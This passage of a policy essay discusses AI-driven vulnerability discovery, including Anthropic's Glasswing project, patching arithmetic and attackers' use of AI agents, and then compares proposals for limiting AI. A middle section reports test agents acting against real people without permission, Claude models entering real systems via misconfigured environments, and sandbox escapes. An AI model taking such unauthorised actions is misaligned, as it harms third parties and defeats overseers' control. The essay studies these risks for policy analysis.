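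In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He is right that outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims, but without the details they can't rule the claims out either, so his flat denial goes further than the evidence. Anthropic has a good reason for its secrecy, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but the secrecy also protects the company from scrutiny.

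In September, Patrick Garrity (2026) reviewed the public part of the open-source record for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and found 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but its ledger showed 202. By November the ledger had nearly 12,000 more findings but only 15 more fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

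| | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| All open-source findings by September | 26,153 | 202 |
| All open-source findings by November | 37,966 | 217 |

Maintainers had never heard of most of these findings, so the last two rows make them look more idle than they were. In September they had received about 2,300 findings that Anthropic had not withdrawn, and had fixed about 9% of those, or 18% if the dashboard was right. Most of the backlog was waiting for someone to check it before it went to a maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support. He also points out that the public record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

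The criticism of the severity ratings is harder to answer. Anthropic's own figures from May had already shown that more than a third of the flaws Mythos Preview rated as serious were either less serious or not real.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant, because attackers exploit very few flaws. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 67,000 new flaws by late September. The exploited flaws equal about 0.2% of the new ones, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's. Attackers also have less chance to exploit a flaw that maintainers fix early, so the number exploited would be low whether the project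 was working well or finding only trivial flaws.

### How attackers use AI

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google thinks it may have prevented a large attack by discovering the exploit early.

Attackers have made more use of flaws that already have patches. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attributed the increase in exploitation more to fast, targeted attacks than to a surge in previously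 unknown flaws. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw, so people who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before its release.

Security researchers used an AI agent to find a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more were within a week. The researchers had used AI as its makers intended, but people who hadn't yet updated their software were still worse off for a time.

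In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Attackers were letting agents run whole stages of real break-ins. Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that in at least one operation, agents turned newly published patches into working attacks and launched them without a person involved, which Google had not seen before.

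The attackers got in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, as attackers have for years, but AI let them work faster and try more targets. The agents were poor at hiding, which made them easier to catch, though Google expects them to improve. Google learned of the operation from a server the attackers had left exposed, so more careful groups may be doing the same thing unnoticed.

### A race between patching and copying

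Simple arithmetic helps in judging whether a project like Glasswing can work. Suppose a body of software has 10,000 serious flaws that a tool like Mythos could find. Defenders have the tool now, and attackers get an equally good one some weeks later. If defenders find flaws at least as fast as they patch them, the number still open to attack at that point is:

10,000 − (flaws patched per week × weeks of lead)

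The number of flaws found per week doesn't appear in the formula. In the table, six months is 26 weeks.

| | Found per week | Patched per week | Lead | Known but unpatched | Not yet found | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300 | 100 | 6 months | 5,200 | 2,200 | 7,400 |
| Twice the finding | 600 | 100 | 6 months | 7,400 | 0 | 7,400 |
| Twice the patching | 300 | 200 | 6 months | 2,600 | 2,200 | 4,800 |
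| Twice the lead | 300 | 100 | 12 months | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |

If defenders find flaws twice as fast but patch them no faster, they only get a longer list of unpatched flaws, which attackers would want to steal. Patching twice as fast helps exactly as much as doubling the defenders' lead over attackers.

But real defenders don't patch in random order. If 1,000 of the flaws could do most of the damage and defenders knew which ones, they could patch all 1,000 in ten weeks. Finding more flaws early is useful if it lets defenders choose which to patch first, but they need good severity ratings to choose well. A tool that rates nine in ten flaws as serious, when maintainers would rate only five in ten that way, doesn't help them choose much better.

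The patching rate should also count only installed patches. If half of the computers running a program never install the update, they remain vulnerable, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the published patch.

All this suggests that defenders would now gain more from AI that checked reports and wrote reliable patches than from AI that found more flaws. In October Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). VulnCheck objects that the scanner leaves maintainers to check the reports, and says that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, so someone has to check them too.

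Nobody knows how long the lead is. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's April result on one test within weeks, completing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts by May. But by then a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10, and Epoch AI found Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

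The institute had estimated in February that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, attackers with six-month-old tools can complete tasks about 40% as long as those defenders can complete with the newest tools. That lead does little to protect anyone who still hasn't patched the flaws that the older tools can find.

The arithmetic also leaves out new code, which brings new flaws. Defenders have an advantage here because they can run the tools before anyone else has the software. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually. The danger is greatest for old programs that are widely used but maintained by few people.

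### Who should have the tools

Restricting access gives defenders more time to fix flaws. At 100 patches a week, every extra month leaves attackers about 430 fewer flaws to use. Schneier adds that finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it. He says this gives defenders an advantage for now, but he expects it to shrink as stronger models reach the public.

But a restricted programme protects people unevenly. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, though it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the programme depends on its suppliers being in it, and a private company decides which organisations can join.

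Since October, Anthropic has offered approved security professionals three levels of access. The Hacker News reports that, on 50 test tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 without approval, 46 at the level meant for defensive work, and none at the level meant for authorised attack testing. At that last level, Anthropic has to rely on having approved the right people.

An approved user can also lose control of the AI. In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing with internet access and some safety filters off acted against real people and organisations without permission, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The institute has said that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other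 incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment. None of these incidents required a malicious user, and the testers were the sort of people a restricted programme would let in. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's newest model of this kind, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding flaws and was less likely to escape from isolated test environments in controlled tests.

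The argument for wide access is that attackers already have good tools, so restrictions mainly hold back defenders who would follow the rules. Wide access would also let volunteers scan their own code and independent researchers test the developers' claims. The weakness of this argument is that Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at building exploits, which attackers need most. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

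As with the drug-design program, Mythos Preview's dangerous ability, exploiting flaws, makes it better at its useful one, finding them. The model raises few false alarms partly because it can build an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. If a developer gave everyone the ability to find and patch flaws but held back the ability to exploit them, the model would send overworked maintainers more reports of flaws that don't exist.

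A third option is not to build the ability. Anthropic says the ability came from its model's general skill at coding and reasoning. This makes sense, because both fixing a program and breaking into it require working out what the code does in situations its author never considered. If so, a developer could avoid the ability only by giving up better programming AI or by finding a way to separate the two. Giving up better programming AI would be a much larger sacrifice than Urbina and colleagues would have made by leaving their program's scoring unchanged.

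Still, a company that expects a dangerous ability and keeps training has chosen to accept it, even if it was aiming at something else. Anthropic says it had been warning about the trend for some time. It could have trained more slowly or waited until it had adequate safeguards. In June it said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had such safeguards. Under proposals to ban or delay such training, individual companies would no longer make this decision.

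### How rivalry weakens restraint

A company that expects its rivals to have the same ability within a year can argue that stopping would achieve little, and that a careful developer should develop it first and warn defenders. Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing is close to this argument. But every developer can consider itself the careful one. If they all act on the argument, they will all develop the ability sooner, and each will have helped make its own forecast about the others come true.

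Competition can occasionally lead companies to withhold their models. After Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said that its own model was just as dangerous and that it wouldn't release it to the public either. Schneier supposes that OpenAI wanted some of the attention. Companies that withhold models for publicity may stop doing so once it no longer attracts attention.

One company can help defenders by holding back a model, but how much it helps depends on how far behind the next company is. Suppose three developers will have a model like Mythos after 6, 9 and 12 months, and each is inclined to release it without good safeguards. If only the first holds back, attackers have to wait until month 9, and defenders who patch 100 flaws a week can fix 1,300 more. If the second developer is only two weeks behind, defenders can fix just 200 more, and the first still loses customers to the second. Defenders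 would gain far more if the second and third held back too, but any of the three could then have the market to itself by releasing first.

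## Proposals for what kind of AI to build

Developers could build a different kind of AI instead of restricting who may use dangerous models. Proposals differ on which human abilities AI may exceed, how general and autonomous it may be, what should keep people in charge, and who should enforce the limits.

### Specialists that learn quickly

Many AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can do whatever people can. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that this is the wrong goal because people are not general either. They say people evolved to be good at a limited range of tasks and don't notice the tasks outside that range. For example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people,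 since an ordinary computer program can beat him.

One proposal is to build "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", AI that can learn to exceed people at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. Its proponents would measure it by how quickly it learns something new, because nobody could test it on every possible skill. They expect specialized AIs to get the best results, so they would use separate ones for folding proteins and folding laundry.

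Part of their argument rests on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Suppose each of three fields may or may not have oil under it, which makes eight possible arrangements. A driller who can afford two wells will find oil in six of the eight, whichever fields they choose, even if they pick the second field after seeing the result from the first. In general:

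Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here f is a problem, such as one arrangement of oil; m is the number of different places tried; d is the list of results; and a and b are any two search methods. The sums run over all possible problems, and over all of them together, neither method is better than the other.

A geologist finds more oil than someone who drills at random, because real oil collects in certain kinds of rock. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI does best when its assumptions fit the task. But the theorem doesn't show that specialists are better than generalists, because even the geologist has no advantage across all possible problems. One set of assumptions can also fit many real problems. For example, neighbouring points tend to be alike in photographs, weather maps and layers of rock.

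Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources spread over an unlimited number of tasks leave almost nothing for each. This would be true if the tasks had nothing in common. But suppose each of ten jobs requires 60 units of training in shared skills, such as language and arithmetic, and 40 units in skills of its own. Training ten separate specialists takes 1,000 units. Training one model that learns the shared skills once takes 460, which leaves 540 units to improve it. However, training on one task can also make a model worse at another.

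Specialised AI programs have a mixed record against general-purpose ones. They still lead in chess, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it concentrated on one problem. In mathematics, Google DeepMind's specialised programs reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but a version of its general-purpose Gemini model reached the gold standard a year later.

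Goldfeder and colleagues answer such cases by arguing that large general models often work by sending each query to specialised parts of themselves. This reply makes their claim hard to test, because a broad model's success then counts as a success for specialisation. The internal routing also matters little to a buyer or a government, for whom a model that can do a thousand jobs is general.

They also doubt that language models are a good basis for AI, because errors accumulate as a model writes. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of 100-step answers will contain no error. But this assumes that nothing corrects the errors. The agents that wrote millions of lines of Lean in 2026 could detect when a step failed and try again.

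Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which could cope with every possible environment. They consider brains general because a brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little time, memory or data and can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.

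Nearly all the tasks outside this tiny fraction are useless. A rule that answers yes or no for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts has to cover about a billion cases, so there are about 2 to the power of a billion such rules. Almost all of them are as meaningless as a list of coin tosses. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their definition, so they can't fairly count such tasks against people.

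Their ideal system could learn any useful task better than people can, which makes it at least as general as what Hassabis means. So the dispute is mostly about the word "general" and whether one model should do everything. They set no limit on how independently the system may act, and they don't say who decides which tasks are useful.

### Powerful tools without autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helps run the Future of Life Institute, proposes a firmer limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025). He would let developers build AI that is highly intelligent, general or autonomous, but not all three at once. According to the essay's website, nobody should build systems that combine all three until they can guarantee that the systems are secure.

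AlphaFold is highly capable, but it performs one task and takes no action on its own. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but leaves any action to its user. None of these would cross Aguirre's line, but an agent would if it outperformed a company's staff at every office job and worked for weeks without supervision.

Autonomy is easier to add to an AI system than intelligence or generality, because it depends partly on the role people give the system and not only on what the system can do. Anyone can ask a chatbot what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again, and a short program can repeat those steps without a person. A developer who sells a general and highly intelligent system as a tool therefore can't be sure that it will remain a tool.

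Aguirre therefore also proposes that governments limit computing power to 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. *Keep the Future Human* says that this would need less international cooperation than one might think, and that people could decide to go further later, after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety.

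The proposal has become harder to apply since Aguirre revised it. Mythos Preview has broad skills and can carry out a long attack on a computer network by itself, so it already has a good deal of all three properties. A government that adopted the proposal now might have to withdraw existing models as well as prevent new ones.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, set out a similar aim in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, and Microsoft formed a team to pursue it. He wanted AI with superhuman abilities to work on particular problems, usually within one domain, with limits on its autonomy. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone, though a companion that people can talk to about anything would span many domains.

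MAI-DxO was the best evidence for the medical part, but it runs on general-purpose language models, so it is narrow only in how Microsoft uses it. Microsoft researchers had already found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, scored 90.2% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a Google model specially trained for medicine.

Microsoft has since put more effort into general models. Suleyman told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the company had to develop its own frontier models, and that he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. In April Microsoft released its own models for transcribing speech, generating speech and making images. Microsoft could still build a superhuman medical system, but these steps don't require it to confine its strongest models to medicine. Microsoft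 also enforces the limits itself, so it can change them.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the term "superhuman AI" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. She distinguishes exceeding human speed or accuracy from being more than human, and fears that confusing the two will lead people to value human judgement and independence less.

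Calling a calculator superhuman at long division misleads nobody. Vallor's criticism has more force against definitions that use performance on a list of tasks to make a claim about people in general. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still be no good at raising a child or comforting a friend, because people mostly do these things without pay.

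The same mistake can affect a decision about jobs. Suppose a hospital lists a nurse's tasks, finds that AI does each one better, and dismisses the nurse. If the list left out noticing when a patient is frightened, that may no longer happen. The hospital could add it to the list, and AI might learn to recognise fear well, but some patients would still want help from someone who can care about them.

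Vallor describes AI that can answer questions, paint pictures and make fake videos. AI can now do more than this, but being able to prove theorems doesn't mean it has feelings. AI can be dangerous without feelings, and Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful but unreliable AI in infrastructure and defence urgently needs better control. Her argument is more useful for deciding which jobs to give AI than for deciding how capable to make it.

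### What a ban would allow

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would permanently ban AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). This definition would still allow a program that was superhuman only at chess or at finding tumours.

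But the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, however narrow the system is. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, quotes one of them, the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Even possessing such a system would be illegal. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to deceive people and to help design chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The ban might cover the drug-design program that Urbina and colleagues directed towards poisons, though that program could do nothing outside chemistry. A poker program that bluffs might count as deceptive, depending on how courts read the law.

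The sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are among the six traits the bill lists, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw leading models that people already use. That conclusion follows from the sponsors' description, though some supporters may want such a ban. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Under the bill, these would have to come from systems with none of the six traits.

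The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's limit, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build such systems. They would also need federal approval to deploy them, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

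The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to how narrow a system is. By published estimates, AlphaZero and AlphaFold each took less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold, so developers could still build programs like them. But DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China that can write code, translate and answer medical questions, also falls below the threshold, at about 3 × 10^24 operations.

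An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had a broader definition that covered AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The system that Goldfeder and colleagues want might qualify before it had learned most of those tasks, because it is meant to learn new ones quickly.

The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses. Casar has said a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI would be a priority.

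### What a speed limit would allow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law that would regulate how companies test AI and control how fast they develop the most advanced systems, rather than ban particular kinds of AI. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside them. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A company could still build any superhuman system, narrow or broad, if it met the law's safety requirements.

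The proposed speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

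Such a limit slows development more when development is fast. If one generation of AI takes 180 days to build the next, a 60-day wait makes the cycle a third longer. If the cycle shrinks to 30 days, the same wait makes it three times as long. A 14-day wait would lengthen these cycles by 8% and 47%, respectively. These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait, but people and older models could continue that work, so the real delay would be smaller. A medical program that isn't used to build other AI could be put to use immediately.

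The table compares the proposals.

| | Abilities that may exceed people's | Limit on generality and autonomy | What keeps people in charge | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Any useful ability | None | Not specified | Nobody |
| Aguirre | Many | No high intelligence, generality and autonomy together | People direct AI as a tool | Governments |
| Microsoft | Those that help solve human problems | Usually one domain, with limited autonomy | Limits in the design | Microsoft |
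| Vallor | No limit proposed | No limit proposed | Respect for human judgement | Not specified |
| The bill | Those in a minority of domains, without the six traits | No superiority in most domains | Federal approval | A new federal department |
| Amodei | Any, subject to safety requirements | A wait before AI helps improve AI | Tests and independent evaluators | Federal and state governments |

### Whether narrow systems stay narrow

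Several of these proposals work only if developers can build an AI that excels in one domain without also giving it general ability. They can do this when the problem has clear boundaries and the AI can learn from a score or from plenty of examples. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess this way without gaining general ability.

Diagnosing a patient from a conversation, by contrast, requires knowledge beyond medicine. MAI-DxO's question about hand sanitiser required some knowledge of medicine, but also of what the product contains and what someone desperate for alcohol might drink. Removing everything outside medicine from such a system would probably make it worse at diagnosis. Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software likewise came from its general skill at coding and reasoning.

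An AI system can be "narrow" because it never learned to do other things or because its developer stops it from doing them. A thief who stole a tumour-detection program couldn't use it to attack a bank, because it has no such ability. A general model that only answers medical questions may still have the ability, and a thief or a persistent user might get around the restriction. Suleyman's essay permits either design, but narrowness makes a system safe only if the system never learned other skills.

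Narrow systems can also become parts of a general one. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialized systems where a task requires it. If a program that designs proteins is connected to a language model that plans experiments and a robot that runs them, the combined system may be able to do things that none of its parts could. A regulator that examined each part separately could approve all three without noticing what they can do together.

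### Whether bounded systems would survive competition

Specialized AI programs remain in use where they are clearly better or cheaper than general ones. A phone can run a chess program that beats every grandmaster, so nobody needs a large language model to play chess. But suppose a hospital can choose between a program that diagnoses 92% of cases correctly and a general assistant that diagnoses 90% correctly and also talks to patients, writes letters and books appointments. It may well choose the assistant. The assistant could also use the diagnostic program as a tool, in which case the specialized program would remain in use but the hospital would still be relying on a general system.

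Competition also discourages limits on AI autonomy. A company whose AI waits for a person to approve every step pays for that person's time, and a rival that drops the approvals can work faster and charge less. Customers may not object if mistakes are rare and mostly harm other people. Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" describes other incentives firms have to automate.

Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment, and that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead, and a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of it. This may be why Anthropic adopted a 14-day limit for itself and proposed a much longer one for everyone, since no leading company would lose its place to another if they all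 had to wait.

An American law wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Aguirre, Amodei and the bill's sponsors all want international cooperation, though Amodei rejects the pause that the sponsors want. Inspectors could count the chips in a foreign data centre and estimate how much computing it could do, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were training a protein-folding program or a general agent. A treaty that limited computing would therefore be easier to verify than one that allowed only narrow AI.
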